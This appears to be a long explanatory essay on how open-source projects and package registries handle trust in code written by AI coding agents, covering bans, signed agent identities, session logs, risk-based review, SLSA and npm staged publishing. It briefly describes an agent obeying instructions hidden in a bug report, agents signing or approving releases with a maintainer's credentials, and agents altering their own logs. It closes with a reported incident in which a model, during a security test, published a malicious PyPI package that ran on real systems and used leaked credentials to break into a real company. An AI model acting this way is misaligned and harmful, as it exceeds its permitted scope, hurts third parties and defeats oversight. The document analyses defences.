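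Projects are changing their rules in different directions. In November 2026, Libreboot, which makes free startup firmware for computers, replaced its total ban on AI-generated code with a policy of reducing it while allowing exceptions (Linuxiac, *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy*, 2026). LibreOffice made its rules stricter the same month. That autumn, a developer of the mapping program QGIS proposed changing its policy to "NOT ALLOWED" (nyalldawson, *Add QEP428*).

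### The ban that Node.js considered

Node.js had its own draft ban, separate from the guidelines that Gonzaga proposed. The *Policy on LLM-generated contributions* would require contributors to be the sole human authors of everything they submit, and editing a model's draft would not be enough. The proposed policy exempted pull request descriptions and comments, and the outside code that Node.js bundles, which other projects maintain under their own rules.

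The ban's proposers admitted that nobody could fully enforce it, since there is no reliable way to tell whether a person or a model wrote a piece of code. They proposed to rely on good faith. A collaborator with a suspicion would raise it in the pull request, the contributor would answer, and the collaborators would try to agree. If they could not, the steering committee would decide. A resemblance to an LLM's style would not be enough, and nobody could cite AI-detection results. The collaborators would consider the contributor's history and ability to respond to review. Lying when asked directly would count against the contributor.

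This procedure uses reputation differently from the petition. The petition's signers thought a good record should not carry over to generated code. Under the draft, a good record would help a contributor rebut the suspicion that their code was generated, so a veteran who used an agent without saying so would be least likely to face questions. The draft evidently hadn't become the rule by 23 May 2026, when Node.js merged the first part of Collina's feature.

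### KeePassXC and the users who left

KeePassXC is an offline password manager with five maintainers. A single fault in it could expose every password a user has. In November 2025 its maintainers added a paragraph on generative AI to their contribution policy and README. They said they would document in the pull request when AI had produced most of a submission, and would review every submission with the same rigor, whoever or whatever wrote it.

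Many users were furious. On 9 November one of the maintainers, Janek Bevendorff, replied on the project's blog that KeePassXC's developers used AI in code review to point out errors that a human might have missed, and to write routine code, tests, and pull requests for simple, focused problems. A maintainer still reviewed every change, and the project's servers ran unit tests, memory checks and CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of flaw. The password manager itself had no AI features, and Bevendorff promised that it never would.

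The announcement made some readers suspicious of the review itself. In haakon's Hacker News thread, *About KeePassXC's Code Quality Control*, one critic asked why the maintainers needed to build a process around AI code if worries about its quality were unfounded. The maintainer droidmonkey replied that they hadn't built the process for AI and had worked this way since 2016.

In the Privacy Guides forum thread *Is KeePassXC still trustworthy if they are allowing AI generated contributions?*, one user explained why they had given up on KeePassXC. The user argued that people have far more experience reasoning about other people's actions than about AI output, and that reviewers look for different kinds of mistakes in a beginner's code than in a veteran's, while a statistical model's output is a different problem again. The user also described AI output as typically sycophantic, meaning it tends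 to please whoever asked for it.

A KeePassXC maintainer replied in the thread to the point about sycophancy. The maintainer wrote that much of sycophancy comes from training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which rewards answers that look nice. Developers of coding models also use rewards based on objective results, such as whether the code passes its tests. The maintainer was therefore not very worried about models producing deceptive code that people could hardly detect, and trusted their own knowledge of the models' limitations and habits.

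This addresses the fear of deception better than it addresses the user's main point about ordinary mistakes. A model trained to pass tests may be less prone to sycophancy, but it can still make errors where a reviewer with years of experience reading human code would not think to look. The maintainer's claim to know the models' habits would answer this concern if true, but users cannot check it.

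Other users stayed. One disliked AI for its effects on society and the environment but trusted the maintainers to check pull requests from both people and models. This user still kept several backups of the password file.

Bevendorff ended his post by asking people who had lost trust in the maintainers why they had trusted them in the first place. "You don't know us, you trust our reputation," he wrote, in a passage that Manual do Usuário's *How should open source software projects handle AI‑generated code?* reproduces. He said the maintainers had earned that reputation by building a stable product. By this account, users trusted KeePassXC because it worked and because the maintainers accepted only what met their standards, not because of who typed the code.

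The users who left had evidently trusted something narrower. Both kinds of trust were compatible with everything users had seen before 2025, because good results, careful review and human authorship had always occurred together. The maintainers' assurances are also limited, because they promised to document AI use only when it accounts for most of a submission, and they record it in the pull request, where few people who install a password manager will look.

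### Do bans reward concealment?

Developers of KDE, a desktop environment for Linux, argued about this in April 2026 in the forum thread *(Sorry to bring up a contentious topic) KDE & AI/LLM policy*. One participant wrote that a skilled user of LLMs produces code that nobody can distinguish from handwritten code, so a blanket ban gives this person a reason to lie. Unskilled users can't hide their use of LLMs, but KDE already rejected most of their work because it failed or because they couldn't justify its design.

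The Node.js case supports part of this. The petition quotes Collina's disclosure that he had used Claude Code. Under a ban, he would have had to give up the feature, write it by hand or hide how he made it. Bevendorff had the same concern at KeePassXC and preferred that contributors disclose their AI use rather than conceal it and break the project's terms.

Supporters of a ban in the KDE thread replied, reasonably, that projects already have rules they can't enforce, such as the rule against submitting code that belongs to one's employer, and rely on contributors' honesty. Nobody proposes to drop the DCO because people can lie when they sign it. One supporter added that concealment had not happened often in projects with such bans, though nobody would notice successful concealment. Another was happy for people to have to lie, because they thought using the technology should be shameful.

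The opponents answered that unenforceable rules breed disrespect for rules in general, and that a project wanting to take an ethical stand should do so in a statement of principles. Petridis (2026), writing about the rival desktop GNOME in *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want*, took the purpose of such policies to be shaping social norms. If so, a ban can do some good even if nobody is caught breaking it.

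A ban on generated code probably influences maintainers with long records the most. They have more to lose than a stranger if somebody exposes a lie, and most of them want to be honest with colleagues they have known for years. But this works only where there are colleagues who can ask about the code. If Ines bans generated code from her date library and then breaks the rule herself, nobody else would know.

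Review alone may not keep out poor work as easily as the April argument assumed. By September, a KDE developer had asked on a mailing list how to handle a flood of low-quality AI merge requests (KDE's name for pull requests), and everyone in the discussion agreed it was a problem. Nate Graham (2026), in *KDE and AI, and you, and me*, had proposed guidelines that would let maintainers ignore or close such requests. The proposal was well received at first but later set off a heated public dispute, after news spread of a conference talk proposing an "AI-native KDE".

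### Code from other people

Bans also cover less of the software than users might suppose. The Gentoo council's ban covers what people write for Gentoo, but most of what a distribution ships comes from other projects. When LibreOffice tightened its policy, Saunders (2026) conceded in *Updated (and more restrictive) policy for LLM usage in LibreOffice development* that avoiding all influence of AI coding tools "is not possible", because the project's dependencies and compilers include AI-assisted code. One project's ban therefore can't guarantee users software written entirely by hand.

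The most serious objection to this view is that maintainers have always vouched for other people's code, which is also the starting point for supporters of the sign-off. If reputation covered only the code a maintainer wrote, nobody could have trusted the Linux kernel. Linus Torvalds called a ban on AI "utterly stupid" in October 2026, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026).

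The objection shows that users trust maintainers' judgement as well as the code they write, but not that this judgement works equally well on every kind of code. When Ines reviews a stranger's patch, she can assume that its author thought about each line, ask them questions, and use their past work to decide how closely to look. Bonzini wrote in his proposal to relax QEMU's ban that a reviewer of AI-assisted code can no longer assume that the submitter has reasoned through every line.

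Users can also see from the commit history when Ines has merged a stranger's patch, but her agent's patches normally list her as the author.

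## The view that agents need their own verifiable identity

If every patch carries Ines's name, her users cannot single out her agent's patches to avoid them or read them more closely. Instead of banning agents' code, some developers would have each agent commit under its own name and key. Each commit would also name the agent's principal, the person who started the session and on whose behalf the agent acts.

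### Why one name is not enough

A user may have good reason to trust Ines and no reason yet to trust her agent. If the two commit under separate names, the user can judge each on its own history. The user can count how many of the agent's changes needed a later fix, and see whether Ines usually comments on its work or merges it within a minute.

Separate identities also allow separate permissions. Ines needs broad rights because she runs the project. Her agent doesn't need the right to publish releases when it is only fixing a leap-year bug, but if it uses her login, it can do whatever her login permits. GitHub can't apply stricter rules to the agent because both use the same account.

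Suppose Ines learns that her agent has been following instructions that a stranger hid in a bug report. If the agent signs commits with its own key, she can revoke that key and search the history for everything the agent committed. If it used her key, she has to revoke her own, and she can't tell from the history which commits to recheck.

Defenders of the sign-off object that listing an agent as the author leaves users with nobody to turn to. Naming the agent's principal as well solves this problem. Companies already work this way, since each employee has a personal login and the company still answers to its customers for what employees do.

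### A separate account for the agent

Bots had their own accounts before coding agents existed. Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's dependencies, commits under its own name on GitHub. Hutchings, who manages GitHub's supply chain security products, announced that GitHub had turned on commit signing for all bots by default.

GitHub signs such a bot's commits and marks them Verified only if the bot itself made the request, as with any GitHub App. Forging a Verified commit therefore requires the bot's credentials.

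Impersonating a coding agent can be as simple as copying the name and email address from one of its commits. safnet's *GitHub Copilot and Signed Commits*, a developer's blog post from June 2025, describes trying this with Copilot, GitHub's coding agent. GitHub displayed the developer's own commit as Copilot's, without a Verified badge. The missing badge didn't reveal the impersonation, because Copilot's real commits were also unsigned at the time. To merge anything from Copilot, the developer had to turn off the repository's rule requiring signed commits. They decided this was worth it, judging that code review and automated scans protected the project more than signatures did.

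### GitHub's signed Copilot commits

In April 2026 GitHub closed this gap for the version of Copilot that runs on its own servers. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* announced that the agent now signs every commit and can work in repositories that require signatures. If Ines gives it the date bug, the process runs like this:

1. She assigns the task. The agent responds only to people who may write to the repository, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*.
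2. It works in a temporary environment on GitHub's servers and can push only to branches whose names begin with "copilot/".
3. Each commit lists Copilot as the author and Ines as the co-author. It also has an Agent-Logs-Url trailer, introduced in GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), which links to the log of the session.
4. The project's automated workflows wait until a person approves them, because GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor. Since March 2026 administrators can turn this off, as GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains.
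5. If the project requires approvals, Ines's own approval doesn't count, according to GitHub's *Review Copilot output*. Somebody else has to approve the pull request.

Without the last rule, Ines could start a Copilot session and then approve its pull request. The record would show different names for the author and the reviewer, although she had directed the work and checked it. GitHub can enforce the rule only because it records who started the session. An agent account with no named principal would make review look more independent than it was.

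The session log shows reviewers Copilot's reasoning and the tools it used, neither of which a commit signature contains. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, anyone with access to the repository can see the agent's cloud sessions by default. Users can archive these sessions but not delete them. Sessions on a developer's own machine stay private unless the developer shares them, and the developer can delete them.

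A git signature covers the commit message as well as the files, so changing the co-author line or the link to the log afterwards would break the signature. This makes the co-author line harder to fake than an ordinary one, which anyone can type. The person who copied Copilot's name in 2025 would now need its credentials too. However, an intruder who took over an account with write access could ask Copilot for a harmful change, and that commit would have a genuine signature. The signature also doesn't show whether Ines read what Copilot wrote.

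### An identity that does not depend on GitHub

GitHub's arrangement works only on GitHub. *Identity-Attributed Git Commits via Tier-Structured Trailers* (Morrison, 2026) proposes one that does not depend on a particular platform. The proposal is an internet draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The version of 9 August 2026 is not a standard and expires in February 2027.

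The draft sorts everyone and everything that contributes to a commit into three tiers, and each tier has its own trailer:

- Acted-By names a person or organisation that holds its own key and can sign.
- Executed-By names a bot with a limited key, whose limits the person behind it publishes.
- Drafted-With names an AI model or tool, which has no key and cannot sign.

A program that checks commits must reject any commit that names a model in the Acted-By line. The grammar therefore prevents the confusion caused by lines such as "Co-authored-by: Claude", which name a model in a field meant for people.

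The signer's public key comes from the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory for domain names, which can also hold short text records. Suppose Ines publishes her key in a record for a domain she owns. When she signs a commit, she adds her handle, the signature and the name of the key. Anyone can then check the commit by fetching the key from her domain's records and testing the signature, without a GitHub account or a list of keys that GitHub maintains. If she replaces the key, she can leave the old one in the record so that her earlier commits still pass.

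The draft recommends that the checking program then show users one of three results. A commit is "verified" if the signature matches the published key, "claimed" if there is a name but no usable signature, and "anonymous" if there is no Acted-By line. Morrison calls failing to distinguish these results a security defect. A forger would need Ines's private key or control over her domain's records. The draft tells checking programs to use DNSSEC, a system of signed DNS records, wherever a domain supports it.

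The signature covers only the commit's tree hash, a fingerprint of all the files in the project at that point. Morrison chose this so that the signature would survive when someone rebases a commit, meaning they replay it on top of newer work, which breaks an ordinary git signature. The choice has two costs:

- The fingerprint changes if a colleague has merged anything else in the meantime, because it covers the whole project and not just Ines's edit. The signature then fails after all.
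- The commit message is outside the signature. Somebody could rewrite the commit, replace one model's name with another's in the Drafted-With line, and leave a signature that still passes.

An optional entry in a public log would tie the signature to one exact commit, but Morrison leaves the design of that log to a future document.

Even a valid signature proves little about the agent. According to the draft, the signature shows only that the key holder vouched for those files. It doesn't show that this person reviewed them, that the named bot or model took part, or that the bot stayed within its permissions. Under the draft, software must not describe a signed commit in words that imply supervision or review. In Morrison's terms, the record can help establish who is answerable for a commit but not what happened when it was made.

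The draft also gives agents less of an identity than its three tiers suggest. Morrison says a bot can add a signature with its limited key, but the checking steps cover only the signature of the person in the Acted-By line. Claude's credit line becomes a Drafted-With line, which puts Ines's agent in the tier without keys. She could name the agent in a standard way but would have no key to revoke.

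### Records of what the agent did

Other designs record the session as well as the name. *Agent Trace* (2026), published by the AI code editor company Cursor, is a shared format for recording which lines of a file came from a person, an AI or a mixture of the two. A full record gives the line numbers, the model and a link to the conversation, but a valid record needs only a file, a range of lines and the word "ai". The format has no field for a signature, and each tool decides where to keep the records.

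Git AI is a working tool that collects the same sort of information. After each edit, the agent runs a command that marks the new lines as its own, and lines a person types between the agent's edits count as human. When the developer commits, Git AI stores the result in a git note, which is text attached to a commit without changing it. The notes travel with the repository, and the tool updates them when somebody rebases or combines commits. Its developers reject programs that guess whether code came from an AI, and rely on agents to report their own lines. Their description mentions no signatures, so anyone who can write to the notes can change the record.

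agentdiff, another open-source tool, does sign its records. Each one holds the agent's name, the model, an excerpt from the prompt and the exact lines. The tool needs no server, so the signing key is presumably on the developer's own machine, where the agent runs too.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), an internet draft dated 31 August, goes further and defines a signed file for a whole session. The file can hold every message, each tool the agent used and what the tool returned, the model's reasoning where the vendor exposes it, and the repository, branch and commit. When Birkholz and colleagues presented an earlier version to the IETF, they summed up the problem as "Agent says it did X. Did it really?" and complained that each vendor keeps logs in its own format.

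Whoever holds the recording system's key signs the file once it is complete. Later changes break the signature, but a valid signature doesn't prove that the contents are true. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an agent in control of its own recording could leave entries out or invent them, and that a thief with a stolen key could forge whole sessions. They list protections for the key, from isolating processes on a development machine to tamper-resistant hardware. They also advise that tools let people remove sensitive material, because prompts can contain passwords and personal details. Readers then have to trust that only sensitive material was removed. The part of the draft that links lines of code to sessions has not yet been tested on real session data.

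In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, Emirdag (2026) proposed in April that an agent's operator sign a record of each significant action and that an independent party also have a role. An outside party can help because the operator has an interest in how the record looks.

A simpler proposal uses the build records that many projects already publish. In Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance*, the build workflow copies the Assisted-by lines from a release's commits into an extra field of the provenance attestation, then signs the attestation through Sigstore. A user could then learn from the package that an AI had helped. But the workflow signs whatever text it finds, so if Ines deletes the Assisted-by line before committing, the attestation will still be valid and will list no AI tool.

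| Design | What it records | Who signs | What a forger would need | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot account without signatures | The agent as author | Nobody | The agent's name and address from any real commit | Whether the agent made the commit |
| Copilot cloud agent | The agent as author, the person as co-author, a link to the log | GitHub | Copilot's credentials, or the login of someone who can give it tasks | Whether the person read the change |
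| Internet draft on commit trailers | The person, the bot and the model | The person | The person's key or control of their domain | Who wrote or reviewed the code, and with which tools |
| Unsigned notes on each line | Lines, model and session | Nobody | Permission to write to the notes | Whether the agent reported its lines correctly |
| Signed session record | Messages, tool use, results and model | The holder of the recording system's key | That key, or control of the recorder | Whether anything is missing |
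| AI credit in the build record | Assisted-by lines copied from commits | The build workflow | Permission to write a commit message | Whether the lines are true |

### One fix recorded three ways

Recall that Ines's library rejected 29 February 2000. Years that end a century are not leap years unless 400 divides them, and her code was missing that last exception. Suppose that an agent fixes the bug by deleting the century rule altogether. The library now accepts 2000, but it also accepts 29 February 1900, a date that never existed. Ines doesn't notice and merges the change. Here is how the commit might look under three conventions:

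| | Maintainer only | Maintainer plus trailer | Signed agent with a named principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Ines | Ines | Copilot |
| Signature | Ines's key | Ines's key | GitHub, on Copilot's behalf |
| Where the agent appears | Nowhere | In a Co-authored-by line | In the author field |
| Where Ines appears | In the author field | In the author field | In a Co-authored-by line |
| Session log | None | None | Linked from the commit |

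Months later, a genealogist finds a baptism dated 29 February 1900 in their database and traces it to this commit.

In the first version, the genealogist sees an ordinary mistake by Ines and has no reason to look for others like it. In the second, they can search the history for the same credit line and recheck those commits, but they will miss any where Ines had switched the line off. In both versions, they have to ask Ines what she told the agent, and she may have forgotten.

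In the third version, the genealogist can list everything Copilot wrote for the library and, if they have access to the log, read how it made this change. They might learn that Ines asked only for the year 2000 to work, and that the agent tested 2000 and 2004 but no years from other centuries. Ines could stop giving Copilot tasks without changing her own permissions. The records would not have prevented the mistake, since GitHub would have marked the faulty commit Verified in all three versions if Ines signed her commits.

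Unlike a sign-off, the co-author line in the third version doesn't certify that anyone has the right to submit the code. A project that uses the Developer Certificate of Origin would still need Ines to add her own sign-off, so it could adopt agent identities and keep the rule that a named person takes responsibility.

### What the designs cost and where they fail

A separate name helps users only if they can use it to judge the next change. They can use Ines's record this way because she is the same person from year to year. Copilot's name covers sessions that thousands of people started, with good and bad instructions, and the vendor can replace the model behind it at any time. A user who learned to trust Copilot's patches in spring might be judging different software by autumn. Records of the model and session help with this, and Git AI's developers say their data can show which models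 and prompts produced code that lasted. But none of these record formats measures on its own whether code lasts, and Cursor lists quality assessment as a non-goal of Agent Trace.

Vendors also gain influence from these records. With Copilot, GitHub sells the agent, hosts the project, signs the commits and keeps the logs. If Ines moved her library to another host, the commits and their signatures would go with it, but the links would still lead to GitHub. Git AI keeps its notes in the repository and works with agents from several companies. But in September, Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026) reported that OpenAI had hired Git AI's founders to help show what Codex is worth to customers. One agent vendor now controls a tool for comparing its agent with its rivals' agents. Even Morrison's draft, which is designed to avoid platforms, relies on a system of handles that Morrison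 specified in a separate document.

Volunteers would have to do much of the work. Under the internet draft, Ines would need to have a domain, publish a key and replace the key safely over time. Safnet noted that signing already puts off casual contributors. Copilot's cloud agent spares her most of this work, but it requires a paid plan, and the signers of the Node.js petition were already unhappy about tools that cost money. Collecting records can be easier. A developer installs Git AI once and then works as before, but its notes are among the easiest records to change.

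The most damaging objection is that an agent on a maintainer's own computer can use the maintainer's credentials. GitHub can keep Copilot's identity apart from Ines's because it runs the agent on its own servers with separate credentials. Claude Code on her laptop uses the git settings, keys and logins already there. Even if she gives the agent its own key, it can still sign with hers if she leaves hers unlocked. Morrison notes that the program that signs a commit often runs with the developer's ordinary permissions and may be able to read the private key. The draft recommends a separate signing service or a hardware device instead.

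Ines could follow this advice by moving her key to a device that she has to touch for each signature, and giving the agent a second key that works without a touch. She would also have to keep the agent's session away from her GitHub login, or the agent could still merge and release as her. Even then, if the agent asks for her signature and she taps the device out of habit, every record will show the commit as hers.

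A signed Copilot commit is therefore good evidence that Copilot made it, but Ines's signature on a commit is not evidence that she wrote it by hand. Morrison's draft forbids checking programs from concluding that no agent took part just because a commit names none. It leaves deliberate concealment to each project's rules, which, like bans on generated code, depend on contributors being honest.

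## The view that trust should rest on checks before release

On the fourth view, each change and each release should have to pass checks that get stricter as the possible damage grows. Neither the maintainer's name nor the agent's should decide whether users trust a release. A single test of 29 February 1900 would have stopped the faulty leap-year fix, whether Ines, Copilot or a stranger had written it.

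The other three views depend heavily on people being truthful or careful about their agents. A test runs the same way on every change, so hiding an agent's involvement doesn't help a change pass.

Matching checks to risk also helps Ines divide her limited reviewing time. A spelling correction in the manual needs less attention than a rewrite of the parser, but she has no written rule for how closely to review each change. If she wrote one, contributors would know what to prepare and users could judge whether her standards were high enough.

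Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, argue that a contributor's identity is now weaker evidence of how a particular change was made. A well-known developer may submit mostly generated code, while a newcomer may have checked an agent's patch by hand. They still think reputation matters, but say it "cannot fully stand in for evidence about a specific change".

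### Evidence that rises with risk

Gao and colleagues propose an Agent Governance Manifest, a file in the project's repository that both people and programs can read. In it, the maintainers divide the project into risk zones and state what evidence a change to each zone needs. The prototype has four zones, which might apply to Ines's library like this:

| Risk | What the prototype includes | Example from the date library |
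|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation only | Correcting the manual |
| Medium | Tests and minor settings | Adding a test for a new date format |
| High | Core application logic | Fixing the leap-year rule |
| Critical | Authentication, dependencies, workflow files and security settings | Editing the release workflow |

A low-risk change may need only a short report. For riskier changes, a project can ask for a fuller report, test results, a link to the issue, known limitations and a list of any missing evidence. For high-risk and critical changes, it can also require a person to confirm that they have inspected the evidence and take responsibility for the change.

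For the leap-year fix, the agent would read the manifest, find that the parser is high risk, make the change and draft the evidence. The contributor would correct the draft and confirm it. A maintainer, perhaps with the help of another agent, would then check the evidence against the manifest for gaps. Only a human maintainer could decide to merge.

Reviewers get evidence about the change itself, but the contributor's prompts and the agent's reasoning stay private, unlike in Copilot's session logs. A genealogist found the bug with the year 1900 months after the merge. A reviewer might have thought of that year beforehand if the evidence had shown that the agent tested 2000 and 2004 but no other century years.

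Gao and colleagues tested the manifest with 15 people, who each used AI agents to help review five sample changes. All the changes came with ordinary materials, such as the code, a description and test output, and some also came with the manifest's documents. With those documents, 37 of 38 reviews gave the change the same risk label as the project's rules. Without them, only 15 of 37 did, and reviewers often treated changes to core logic or workflows as routine.

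This result is weaker than it looks because the extra documents included a summary of the risk. The test mostly shows that reviewers can find a risk already described to them. It didn't measure whether they found more faults in the code.

A separate group of 15 people had agents prepare the evidence for 45 changes. All the final packages stated the risk level and the outstanding approvals correctly, but no participant changed the risk label or any of the evidence in the agent's draft. The drafts may have needed no correction, or people may have confirmed them without looking closely.

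The researchers also examined 50 GitHub repositories as they stood in June 2026. Almost all ran automated checks, and 29 had files with instructions for AI agents working on the code. Only two had any rule about the evidence required for AI-assisted or high-risk changes, and none had project-wide rules that tied together risk, evidence, responsibility and review. Gao and colleagues picked the repositories by hand and wrote the standard themselves, so the fact that no repository met it partly reflects how demanding it is.

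The manifest helps honest contributors most. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't stop anyone from ignoring the rules or making a false declaration, and that projects wanting stronger guarantees need signatures, attestations or rules enforced by their hosting platform.

Somebody also has to choose the tests. The agent that deleted the century rule tested two years, and both passed. If Ines lets an agent write both the fix and its tests, the tests can miss the same cases as the fix. Her users would still be relying on her judgement, but now about what to test.

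### Showing that a project followed its rules

Users who rely on a project's checks need to know that nobody skipped them. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA, is an OpenSSF specification that grades how projects produce software. The provenance attestations on npm and PyPI cover the path from a commit to a package. Version 1.2 of the specification, which SLSA (2025) released in November of that year, added a source track for what happens before that, when people write, review and merge the code. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels:

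- **Level 1:** the project keeps its code in a version control system such as git.
- **Level 2:** the project's hosting platform preserves the history of its branches and records who made each change, when, and under which rules.
- **Level 3:** the platform enforces the project's own rules on protected branches, for example that tests must pass before a merge.
- **Level 4:** two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected branch.

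The platform also issues an attestation of the level each commit has reached, so users don't have to study the project's settings. A rule counts only while it stays on, so if Ines switches off her tests for one hurried release, she can no longer claim to have enforced them continuously and has to start again from a later commit.

An agent can't be one of the two trusted people at level 4, because SLSA defines a trusted person as a human. Oddly, this means a maintainer faces a stricter check after giving the agent its own identity. If Copilot submits the leap-year fix under its own name, two people have to review it. If Claude Code writes the same fix on Ines's laptop, the platform records Ines as the uploader and requires only one colleague's review, so that colleague may be the only person who has read the code.

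SLSA also lets a project exempt a "trusted robot", an automated program whose identity and code no single person can influence. Its examples are Dependabot and bots that move code from one repository to another. Coding agents seem a poor fit for this exception because whoever starts a session has so much influence over what the agent does.

Ines could in principle reach level 3 alone if her platform supports it, but she can't reach level 4 until she finds a second person she trusts.

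OpenSSF has also been drafting a policy on AI contributions to its own projects. *Add AI Contribution Policy for OpenSSF Technical Initiatives* (justaugustus, 2026) opened as a pull request on 28 April and was still open in May. The first version required contributors to disclose any use of AI. Its proposer, Stephen Augustus, then narrowed this requirement, reasoning that developers use many tools and that the choice of tool doesn't change what reviewers have to evaluate.

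Under the revised draft, contributors have to disclose AI use only when an agent worked with no human in the loop, or when they haven't meaningfully reviewed the AI's output and can't fully explain it. Projects don't accept contributions made with no human in the loop unless they have chosen to permit them. The permission has to cover specific actions by an identifiable agent, name a responsible maintainer and be revocable.

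One reviewer, Tracy Ragan, warned that disclosure and extra review would add work for small teams. Augustus saw little difference between a person running git's sign-off command and an agent running it under that person's guidance. The reviewer arewm replied that if agents add the sign-off line automatically, maintainers can no longer take it as evidence that a person was involved. By this argument, at least one check has to be something only a person can do.

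### npm's approval queue

npm has put a check of this kind at the last point before users receive the code. Proof of presence is evidence that a person took part in an action at the time it happened. For npm, this means that a human steps in and completes two-factor authentication (2FA), a second login step on top of the password. Automated workflows usually lack it, because they have no convenient point at which a person can step in. Staged publishing, which became generally available in May 2026, adds one.

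Suppose Ines also publishes a JavaScript version of her date library on npm. Combining staged publishing with trusted publishing works like this:

1. She limits the package's trusted publisher to staging. From then on, npm rejects any attempt by the workflow to publish directly.
2. She pushes a version tag. The workflow builds the package and runs `npm stage publish`, which puts it in a queue where users can't install it. This step needs no second factor, and any type of token with the right permission can do it.
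3. Ines or another maintainer looks at the queue on npm's website or from the command line. They can download the package to inspect it.
4. A maintainer who may publish the package approves or rejects it, and has to pass a 2FA challenge to do either. If they approve, npm releases the version.

The workflow can't approve a staged version itself. npm accepts the workflow's short-lived token for publishing and staging but refuses it for every other staging command, including approval. This is deliberate, because otherwise anyone who gained control of the workflow could stage a harmful version and approve it a moment later. With this restriction, they would also need a maintainer's second factor to approve it.

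The maintainer doesn't have to approve straight away, so there is time for more checks. nuqs' *Staged publishing for supply-chain security* describes how this JavaScript library splits each release into draft, validation and final phases. A person starts the draft phase, which runs the full test suite, stages the package and prepares the release notes.

Staging achieves little if packages can still be published without it. npm warns that staging alone doesn't make an account more secure, and advises maintainers to stop tokens from publishing their packages directly.

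The riskiest of these are granular access tokens that let a script skip 2FA. In July 2026, GitHub announced that it would restrict them in two stages (*npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*). By the end of that month, they could no longer create other tokens, add maintainers or change trusted publishing settings, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). Around January 2027, they will also lose direct publishing and will only be able to read private packages and stage new versions for a maintainer to approve.

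Even then, npm won't require a person to approve every release. A trusted workflow can still publish directly unless the maintainers have limited it to staging. A project that replaces its old tokens with trusted publishing but doesn't set that limit could release whatever its agent has merged and tagged.

Developers disagreed about how much staged publishing would help. InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available* quotes the security researcher Adnan Khan, who urged everyone who publishes to npm to turn the feature on that day, and a Hacker News commenter who called it a "band aid". Others doubted that enough maintainers would use an optional feature. Khan's advice is sound for a project whose workflow might be hijacked, but the staging queue doesn't test the code.

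### PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems

PyPI doesn't have an approval queue yet, and its newest restriction protects old releases. A release can contain several files, such as ones for different versions of Python, and maintainers used to be able to add more long afterwards. Anyone who stole a publishing token could therefore have added a harmful file to a release that users had trusted for years.

Since July 2026, PyPI has rejected new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days*. Its staff knew of no case in which attackers had added files to an old release. Developers had discussed the rule in 2024 but dropped it because some projects added files to old releases to support new Python versions. They reconsidered it in March 2026, after attackers compromised two popular packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx. In PyPI's data, only 56 of the top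 15,000 packages had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release.

This rule doesn't involve a person and doesn't affect a bad new release, which npm's queue is meant to stop. Python developers plan to add staged previews through a proposed standard, PEP 694, and in June 2026 they began discussing whether to make staged releases a separate proposal. Until staged previews are available, Ines can require a named person's approval on GitHub before her workflow publishes to PyPI. But GitHub would enforce that pause, so an agent that can use her GitHub login might be able to approve the release.

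*Two factor authentication across package registries* (2026) compares the rules that registries had in August:

| Registry | Who must use a second factor | Human approval of automated releases |
|---|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | Anyone publishing, apart from trusted workflows and bypass tokens | Available but optional |
| PyPI (Python) | Every account since January 2024 | Under discussion |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | Owners of packages with over 180 million downloads | No queue |
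| crates.io (Rust) | Nobody, under the registry's own rules | No queue |
| Packagist (PHP) | Nobody yet, though a requirement is planned | Planned |

RubyGems also lets a package's maintainer require two-factor authentication (2FA) from all its owners. Developers log in to crates.io through GitHub, so their crates.io accounts are only as well protected as their GitHub accounts. The crates.io team has discussed refusing GitHub accounts without 2FA but hasn't done so. Both registries support trusted publishing, so a workflow can release a package with no person involved.

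### What can get past the approval step

When npm launched staged publishing, a package had to exist on the registry before anyone could stage a new version of it, so every package's first release skipped the approval queue. According to npm's *Staged publishing*, npm now publishes a placeholder version of a new package, numbered 0.0.0-stage, and holds back the real one until a maintainer approves it.

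Making sure that the approver reads the code is harder. npm's website shows the approver the package's name, version, publisher and checksum, and lets them download the contents but doesn't require it. Some maintainers who release dozens of packages together complained about approving each one separately, so npm is introducing batches of up to 100 packages that a maintainer can approve with a single 2FA challenge. Batches make the queue manageable for large projects, but they also let someone release 100 packages at once without opening any of them. Even an approver who reads all the code may miss a fault.

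npm also doesn't ask for a second person. Any maintainer with publishing rights can approve a version, including the one who started the release. If Ines asks her agent to fix a bug and tag a release and then approves it herself, nobody else has to look at it. Her users can infer that someone with her second factor wanted to release this version, but not that anyone has read it.

An agent on Ines's computer might weaken even that inference. npm accepts security keys and passkeys, which normally need a touch, fingerprint or PIN, but it also accepts short codes from an authenticator app. Ines could give her agent a code and tell it to approve the release. If the app runs on the laptop the agent controls, the agent might be able to read the code without her. The package would be published the same way in each case.

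GitHub recommends approving releases from a trusted device. For a maintainer who uses agents, this ought to mean a phone or a hardware key that no agent session can reach, so that an approval would show that a person was present.

### The package that a Claude model published

An account owner's approval is a useful check only if the owner is a person. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos 5 had opened an account on PyPI and published a malicious package during a cybersecurity test.

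Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains how this happened. The model's task was to break into a fictional company. It was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. It published the package so that the fictional company's systems would install it. The package was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials leaked from that system to get into the company's systems. PyPI's security systems then removed the package automatically.

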